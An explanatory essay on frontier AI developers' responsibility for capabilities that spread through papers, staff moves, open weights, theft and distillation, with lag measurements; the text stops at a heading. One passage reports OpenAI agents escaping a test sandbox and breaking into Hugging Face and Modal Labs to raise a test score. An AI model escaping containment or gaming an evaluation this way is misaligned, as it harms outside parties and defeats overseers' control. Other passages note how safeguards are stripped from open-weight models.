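# The Responsibility of Frontier AI Developers for Capabilities That Spread Across the Industry

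## The argument and the kinds of responsibility it concerns

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. As of late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI compete with them in the United States, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release strong models that anyone can download. These companies all work in much the same way, and when one reaches a new level of ability the others tend to follow within months. Some people conclude that no single company can be specially to blame for the dangers, because its rivals would have created them anyway, but critics call that an excuse.

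A model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The developer trains it by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model, so OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and let customers send requests over the internet. They can then apply safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests, watching for misuse and closing accounts.

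An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. The developer cannot take it back afterwards, and users can easily remove its safeguards. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind these models, explained that a user can delete the code that enforces safety conditions or train the model a little further until it stops refusing requests. He also saw benefits in open release, which spreads power more widely and provides models that his own group uses in its research.

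Here, a capability is something a model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, whether or not its developer allows it. A technique is a method for building or training models, which many developers can know and use at once.

### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Frontier developers share their techniques.
2. So each of them reaches the same capabilities.
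3. So each of them exposes the same people to the same harm.
4. So if one of them abstained, that would prevent nothing.
5. So no single developer is uniquely culpable, meaning uniquely open to moral blame.

People usually assert only that abstaining would prevent nothing, and leave the listener to fill in the rest of the argument. The full argument contains four separate inferences, and each needs its own support.

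The claim that developers share techniques refers to knowledge spreading through published papers, engineers who change employers, open-weight models, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The route affects how a developer should be blamed. A company that published its method and a company whose rivals copied its model without permission have both contributed to the spread, but only the first chose to share its work.

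Equal techniques give equal capabilities only if chips, money, data and staff roughly match as well. We can measure how closely capabilities match by the lag between the first model reaching some level and a rival's model reaching it. If the lag is a few weeks, "the same capability" is a fair description. If it is a year, the leader has created a danger that nobody else could have created during that year, and that time matters to a hospital trying to patch its software.

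The inference from equal capability to equal harm looks weaker still. Harm depends on who can use a model, how many people can use it and what safeguards are in place. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that some harms, such as damage to users' mental health, probably grow with the number of users. A company with a billion users would then cause more of this harm than a company with a million, even if their models were identical.

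Whether abstaining would prevent anything is a counterfactual question. The best evidence comes from cases in which a developer held something back, as Anthropic did when it kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026. The answer also depends on whether abstaining means never training a model, training it but keeping it in-house, or releasing it three months later with better safeguards. Even if rivals made it pointless to forgo training the model, a three-month delay could still be well worthwhile.

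The final inference is moral, and measuring the industry will not settle it. It depends on what philosophers say about overdetermination, where several causes were each enough to produce an outcome, so removing one would not have changed it. Courts face a related problem when several defendants may each have contributed to one injury.

### Four meanings of "responsibility"

Calling a company responsible for a harm may mean that it caused the harm, that it deserves blame, that it owes compensation (in law, a matter of liability), or that it has a duty to do something from now on. In ordinary cases these go together, which is why we use one word for all of them. But a company can be responsible in one sense and not in another, as an accident from the summer of 2026 shows.

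In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. OpenAI wrote that October in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

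There is little dispute about causation, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test. Blame depends on whether the company should have foreseen the escape, and on whether its controls were good enough for models whose safeguards it had itself reduced. Compensation is a separate question, because the law sometimes makes a party pay for damage even when it took every reasonable precaution. A rival with a clean record that read about the break-in the next morning had caused nothing, deserved no blame for the incident and owed Hugging Face nothing. Its only responsibility was forward-looking. If it ran the same kind of test, it had a duty to check its own controls before the next one.

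A company can also deserve blame for carelessness without having caused a particular harm. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late summer 2026, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that it was "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. If Benton is right, two companies could have been about equally careless even though only one of them caused that attack.

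People easily confuse these meanings of responsibility. For example, OpenAI concluded from its own accident that the whole industry needs stronger standards. That is a reasonable claim about what everyone should do next, but it doesn't spread the blame for what happened in July to other developers.

The five-step argument makes a similar switch. Its claim about abstention concerns causation, specifically whether one company's conduct makes a difference, but its conclusion concerns blame. The argument does not address compensation or what a developer ought to do in the future, though the latter is what most people who use the argument want to settle.

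### Not uniquely culpable, or not culpable

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, alike in every respect mentioned in the argument. We could blame A alone, B alone, both, or neither. Blaming just one would be arbitrary because the two are alike, and "not uniquely culpable" means only that we should reject those two verdicts. Both developers could still be to blame, and people do reach that verdict. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he saw as its race with OpenAI, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He could accept all five steps of the argument and still hold that view.

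The step from "not uniquely culpable" to "not culpable" requires an extra premise. People use at least three such premises, which are easy to confuse.

One argument, from futility, is that nobody is to blame for a harm that would have happened without them. Philosophers discuss this as replaceability. Anyone who accepts it without limits must also accept that if five companies build the same dangerous thing, and each would have built it regardless of the others, none of them is to blame.

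Another plea is that slowing down alone would put a developer at a disadvantage. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, described "intense competitive pressure" against doing so. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better for itself by pressing on, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. Restraint by one party does some good, but that party bears the loss while others get the benefit. A developer that makes this plea therefore gives up the claim that abstaining would prevent nothing, and asks for understanding on other grounds.

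The remaining premise is that abstaining would do harm because more careless companies would then lead development. A developer that argues this is claiming to have done the right thing, which is a justification and a much stronger claim than an excuse. The premise is also in tension with the claim that abstaining is futile. If a company's presence at the frontier makes the world safer, the company is not replaceable, and it is accountable for whether its presence really has that effect.

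Even the modest conclusion holds only as far as A and B are alike. The five steps cover the existence of a capability, but not how a company guards its model, what it tells the public or how it deals with lawmakers. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. If Bores is right, the existence of similar models elsewhere does not excuse this conduct.

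### Who uses the argument, and for what

Developers use the argument mostly to explain what they will and will not promise. The clearest case is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment, and the July revision keeps the same reasoning, which is that the overall risk depends on several developers, and if one paused while the rest went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's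 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second reason for the change, that the old policy attached such burdensome consequences to dangerous capability levels that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached them.

In an appendix to the same policy, Anthropic makes a promise that weakens the excuse. It will delay development as needed if it has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. So by Anthropic's own account, the behaviour of rivals counts only while they are close behind. The size of its lead therefore affects what the company owes, as well as its competitive position.

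OpenAI applied similar reasoning to safeguards. In 2025, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds when competitors' models already exist. They thought this unusual, remarking that an airline would have trouble persuading a regulator that it may cut its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. OpenAI's clause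 may change, since the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Governments make a version of this argument about countries rather than companies. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Others start from nearly the same premises and argue for regulation. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, finds no reason to think Anthropic's model is unique. It concludes that decisions about releasing such models are "more than one company's responsibility" and calls for independent audits and mandatory disclosure. *After Mythos*, by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that capabilities escape any one developer's control through research diffusion,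 open-weight releases and unauthorised distillation. It recommends independent oversight before a model's release, but concedes that even this would not reach techniques that spread through research. Both pieces praise Anthropic for its caution, and both argue that because one company's power is limited, all developers should be under a duty. This inference is sounder than concluding that a developer is blameless, because it does not depend on the claim that restraint achieves nothing.

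Writers on AI disagree in late 2026 about whether a company that fears its own product must stop even if its rivals don't. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander rejects the view that it must "stop unilaterally" and raise awareness. He would prefer a global pause. Failing that, he wants the companies that take the danger seriously to stay ahead and use their lead for safety research at the last possible moment. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argues that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Both writers are making claims about consequences, and neither needs to hold that the leading companies are blameless.

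Critics dispute the claim that stopping would achieve nothing. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the refrain that someone else will just build the technology. Its author doubts that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could close and announce that its product might end the human race without influencing any government or rival. The author also admits that a shutdown would probably not bring about sane regulation or a coordinated slowdown. That concession is fair, but it doesn't show that a shutdown would prevent nothing. In his speech at the UN Security Council (2026), Bengio complained that the companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution and "say they are locked in a race".

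Bengio has also applied the criticism to himself. In an open letter in *Transformer* (2026) to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work, he wrote that his own deep learning research had helped lead to the present danger. Many people developed deep learning, so he could claim to be replaceable as plausibly as any company can. Instead, he describes motivated reasoning, saying that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and told himself that others would find the fixes in time. A convenient belief can still be true, and whether rivals would have developed the same capabilities anyway depends first on how capabilities pass from one developer to the next.

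## How a capability passes from one developer to others

A rival that wants to match a leading model can either obtain the finished model or assemble the ingredients used to make it. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) divides those ingredients into techniques, data and hardware. Toner leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Some of these are much easier to transfer than others. An engineer can take a training method out of a company by remembering a single sentence, while a finished model is a file of perhaps several terabytes. Chips can't be copied, so the rival has to buy, rent or smuggle its own.

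### Papers, people and proof that something works

A published paper makes a technique available to every developer on the same day, though a competent team may need weeks or months to reproduce the work. The company that employs the researchers decides whether to publish, but it cannot control who uses the technique afterwards. Distillation spread this way. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", a 2015 paper from Google, described it as a way to transfer what large models had learned into a smaller one. Google is now among the companies complaining that rivals use distillation on their models.

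Papers rarely pass on a whole capability, because authors leave out a good deal of practical know-how. That know-how spreads when researchers change jobs. Toner notes that a secret technique is often only a few sentences long and that researchers frequently carry such secrets from one employer to the next, sometimes across borders. The new employer can use the secret as soon as the researcher starts work. The old employer can try to prevent this by telling fewer people or paying them enough to stay, but internal secrecy slows its own research, and California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce non-compete agreements.

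When a company announces a new capability, its rivals learn that the capability is possible, even if the company publishes no research and loses no employees. This knowledge is valuable because a single experiment can cost millions of dollars, and a rival that knows which direction worked can stop spending on the others. A company could prevent this only by keeping the capability secret, which it can't do while selling a product based on it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release but still revealed to its rivals how good a model could be at finding software flaws.

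Two teams can also discover the same idea independently, because developers train similar networks on much the same internet text. In that case, the first team has no control over the second. Independent discovery is the only one of these routes that fully supports the claim that rivals would have developed the capability anyway. In the others, the follower's progress depends at least partly on another developer having done it first.

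### Releasing and stealing weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can download the whole capability and build on it without paying for the original training. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* relays an explanation from people in the field for how Chinese laboratories keep up: DeepSeek releases a strong base model (one trained on a large amount of text, with little further training), and the others close the remaining gap by doing that further training themselves.

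The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Kimi K2.5's successor, Kimi K3, was the largest open-weight model yet when Moonshot announced it in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Moonshot later published the weights with a technical report and tools for running AI agents, according to The Decoder, so the release passed on techniques as well as the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

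Anyone who steals a closed model's weights gets the model's capabilities. Toner considers the weights a frontier developer's most important secret, and says that stealing a file of that size is difficult but possible. Toner's testimony describes thefts of other material. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it builds its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers. Better security would make such thefts harder, and Toner cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND that found many improvements the companies could make immediately.

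### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. A company already sells those answers, so getting them doesn't require a break-in. The company training the student opens accounts with the service that runs the teacher and sends a very large number of requests, usually concentrated on the skills it wants, such as fixing software or working through mathematics. It saves the replies, throws out the bad ones, and trains the student on the rest, adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce those replies.

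In the 2015 method, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer, but a customer of a commercial service usually sees only the text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's practice as a kind of synthetic data, or training material written by a model. The teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's attempts at them, and the student then learns from its own successes and failures instead of copying.

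The most valuable replies for training another model include the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before it answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a very small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Llama's score on a set of grade-school word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with only 3.4% when it was trained on questions and final answers alone. Part of the gain may have come from learning how to lay out a solution, since a starting score below 1% probably means that the untrained model seldom answered in the expected form.

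The traces helped much less on harder mathematics. Training on answers alone raised the student's score from 1% to about 11%, and training on full solutions raised it to between 12% and 16%, depending on the teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) suggests that a student also learns less reliably when it is already fairly close to its teacher. Distillation did not reliably help on any of the three tasks where the teachers led the students by 26 to 29 points. These students are small models, and a large laboratory with its own research staff could well do better.

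*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that a model trained to imitate another (a "student" imitating a "teacher") tends to get much worse over the many steps of a long task. The student was trained mostly on examples of the teacher doing well, so its first mistake puts it in a situation its training barely covered, and it is likely to make another. A short benchmark may never reveal this, so a student can come close to its teacher's published scores and still do much worse on work that takes several hours.

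Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), points to wider transfer than these experiments suggest. It says that copying a model's general reasoning improves the student model on tasks that the copied exchanges hardly touched, including dangerous ones in biology and hacking. It also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. This is unsurprising because a student trained on coding sessions sees few refusals, and the monitoring and account bans stay with the original company. OpenAI has made the same point about lost safeguards, as NDTV reported.

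### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

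MiniMax accounted for roughly four-fifths of the traffic, with over 13 million exchanges aimed at coding and agents' use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered those skills as well as data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, but its requests were well chosen for training. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a marking scheme. It also asked for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thought was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from censored subjects.

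Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So a follower with working accounts can start collecting outputs from a new model almost immediately, and the delay comes from the training afterwards.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier in a memo to the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American laboratories (quoted in Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions through intermediaries that hid the source of their requests, and that employees had written code to collect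 outputs automatically.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used its announcement to argue for export controls on chips. But it described its evidence in some detail, saying it had used request data to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek and had matched such data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI's separate account of DeepSeek's conduct also makes the general pattern hard to dismiss, although the exact counts rest on Anthropic's word.

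None of the three laboratories had answered publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. The Chinese government responded in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the charges "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) reports that some researchers also complained about the lack of evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distillation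 on a wide scale, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Anthropic's September report was much larger than its February one. It named seven laboratories, including the original three.

| Laboratory | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Over 23 million, May to July |
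| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran a reseller through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to lawmakers, citing 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September figure covers some of the same period, so the two figures should not be added together. Some of the newer accusations go beyond ordinary distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training.

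The main objection to all this is that distillation is ordinary practice. That is true of the technique, and Anthropic agrees. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. MarketWatch reported that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) that China's commerce ministry repeated the objection in September, calling distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use.

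Google owns the models it distils, and Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, but using fake accounts to gain access is not ordinary practice. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy organisation SCSP, treats authorisation as the key distinction, which seems right.

Critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg, in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026), noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. This may affect how much sympathy the company deserves, but it has no bearing on whether Claude's capabilities reached its rivals.

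### How much distillation narrows the gap

Estimates of how much Chinese companies rely on distillation differ widely. In September 2026, three American security agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that concerns were largely overblown because distillation takes up only a small part of training. Toner thought it unlikely to be the sole or even primary reason that Chinese companies are so close behind.

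Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that the gain from any given campaign is difficult for outsiders to measure. SCSP also concedes that benchmark scores cannot separate a laboratory's own progress from what it gained by distillation.

A rough calculation shows why both camps have a case. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 words each, which is only a guess, they totaled 26 billion words. Developers train frontier models on trillions of words, so this would be around 1% of a model's training data or less. But those words would be unusually good training material for the skills MiniMax wanted, and MiniMax would use them late in training, when a little good data can make a large difference.

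The models' performance gives mixed evidence of distillation. Kimi K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, but an independent British test found it far behind in hacking ability, and it was also weak in mathematics. The Decoder took these gaps as a possible sign of distillation. A White House memorandum had said in April that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The next day, Lebovic argued in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking abilities of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that the next version, GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking.

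Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which is not open to the public, so Zhipu apparently did not copy it directly. But Anthropic did catch Zhipu collecting solutions to hacking exercises from another American company's top model shortly before Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the answers. It may have combined that material with its own work, but outsiders can't tell in what proportion.

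The gap in spending is another reason to think that followers get outside help. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Distillation could make up for part of that gap, but so could open-weight models, published research and clever engineering.

How much rivals gain from distillation matters for the argument that a leader's restraint is futile. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". If so, these rivals would have arrived later, or with weaker models, had the American companies not built and sold theirs. A developer can't consistently claim that its competitors depend on its work and also that they would have done just as well without it. If Brand and Toner are closer to the truth, the futility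 argument is stronger, at least for distillation.

### From o1 to R1

Training models to reason at length before answering is now standard in the industry, and the practice spread through nearly every channel except theft. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. Unlike earlier chatbots, which mostly started answering at once, o1 first wrote a long chain of reasoning, in which it could try an approach, detect a mistake and start again.

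OpenAI published the test scores and the general idea. It had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Results kept improving with more of this training and with more time for the model to think. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the data. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

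Other researchers had to infer the rest. Many guessed that o1 needed a complicated setup, such as a second model to grade every reasoning step or a chess-style search through branching lines of thought.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and a paper explaining the relatively simple method used to train it. DeepSeek gave a base model it had already built mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. Through this training, the model came to reason at length and to check and correct its own work. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried step-by-step grading and tree search without much success.

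Moonshot published a report on its Kimi k1.5 model on the same day. According to the encyclopedia article *Moonshot AI*, the company too claimed to match o1 through reinforcement learning, without tree search or a model to grade each step. The fact that two laboratories published much the same method on one day is good evidence that they rediscovered it, but they might not have looked for it so soon if OpenAI hadn't shown that it worked.

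Whether DeepSeek also copied from OpenAI is disputed. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. It also reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" of distillation. Mahmood, in written testimony to a House committee, stated as fact that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1. DeepSeek said in a later version of its paper, published in *Nature*, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though web pages in its training data contained text written by OpenAI's models.

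OpenAI did not show customers o1's reasoning traces, which counts against the strongest form of the charge because a student model learns most from these traces. Other OpenAI outputs could still have improved the base model that DeepSeek started from. Most likely, DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, worked out the training method itself, and perhaps got some of its data from OpenAI's models.

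The technique then spread widely. DeepSeek had used R1's outputs to train smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta to reason, and it published those models too. Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and Anthropic and xAI released theirs in February 2025. OpenAI's secrecy about its method had therefore given it a lead of a few months over the strongest laboratories. Weaker laboratories, which might never have worked out the method themselves, got it because DeepSeek chose to publish it.

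### What the originating developer can control

Distillation is the hardest channel to classify. A developer can stop it completely by not selling access, and the lack of attempts against Mythos suggests that restricting access to approved customers prevents much of it. Weaker restrictions don't reliably stop it. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to laboratories, which use them for distillation without having to send Claude any requests themselves.

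Developers can also make their models' outputs less useful for distillation. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing all of it, though *The Distillation Game* found that a student model still learned a fair amount from summaries. Stricter customer checks would catch more distillers, but Toner warns that they would also block legitimate customers.

Safeguards on one developer's model can also push distillation towards a competitor's. Zhipu first tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

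| Channel | What passes | How fast | Originator's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | A technique | At once, then weeks or months to reproduce | Chosen |
| Release of weights | The whole capability, with safeguards that users can remove | The time of a download | Chosen, and irreversible |
| Distillation from a public service | Skill at the targeted tasks and some general reasoning, without the safeguards | Collection can start within a day; training takes longer | Preventable at a cost: fewer customers, stricter checks, less visible reasoning |
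| Staff who change employer | Unpublished methods and know-how | From their first day in the new job | Partly preventable at a cost: higher pay, more internal secrecy |
| Theft of weights | The whole capability | The time it takes to copy the file | Preventable at a cost: heavy spending on security |
| Knowledge that something can be done | A direction for research | The day of the announcement | Not preventable once the company announces or sells the product |
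| Independent discovery | Nothing | Depends on the follower's own research | Not preventable |

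## How closely developers match one another, and why

Some leading models are nearly interchangeable, but others are most of a year apart, even though capabilities can spread in many ways. The measured gap depends on which skill we test and how we convert a difference in scores into a length of time.

### How to measure a lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. A single benchmark is a poor measure of the whole industry, because a developer may have trained its model for that test and because strong models eventually all score close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using all the scores together to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models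 appeared in September 2024.

We can measure how far a follower is behind the leader by the difference in points on a given day, or by the lag, which is how long ago the leader's best model was as good as the follower's is now.

Working out how closely developers match one another takes some judgement. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, in November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 has the lower score, but the margins of error overlap widely, so the two models could well be equally capable.

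Epoch AI deals with this by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It generously counts the follower as level if the follower comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. Epoch applied this test to the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. If the follower had to score strictly higher, the average would be six months. A rough cross-check gives almost seven months, because open models were eight points behind on average and the rate of progress was 14 points a year. Four months is therefore the low end of what these data support.

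In October 2025 Epoch AI had put open models' average lag since January 2023 at about three months. The confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the later rise to four months is no real evidence that open models are falling further behind. The lag also varied widely. DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 there was briefly no gap, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

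### Hacking, and tests that developers haven't seen

A general index may be a poor guide to any one dangerous skill. Britain's AI Security Institute tests hacking directly, with 70 short tasks and "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack step by step. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the ranges, it only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI put less trust in the range result because it had fewer ranges than short tasks and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. For open models released between January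 and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, similarly found that GLM-5.2 performed as well overall as a closed model about six months older, and as well in hacking as one four months older.

AISI warned in July that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring. By the end of the year, one open model had at least come close. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new ranges. Anthropic's model dates from June, while Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November.

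Epoch AI also keeps a version of its index for hacking alone, on which the lag is somewhat longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3, the best open model on that index in October 2026, with the closed models that led six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on interpreting photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

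| What the test covers | When | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| General abilities of GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
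| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking index (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking on new ranges (AISI) | December 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

Most of these benchmarks are public, so developers can practise for them. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see, compared with four to six months on public ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because developers of open-weight models work harder at raising public scores. The testing itself may also explain some of the difference. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the score.

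### Unreleased models

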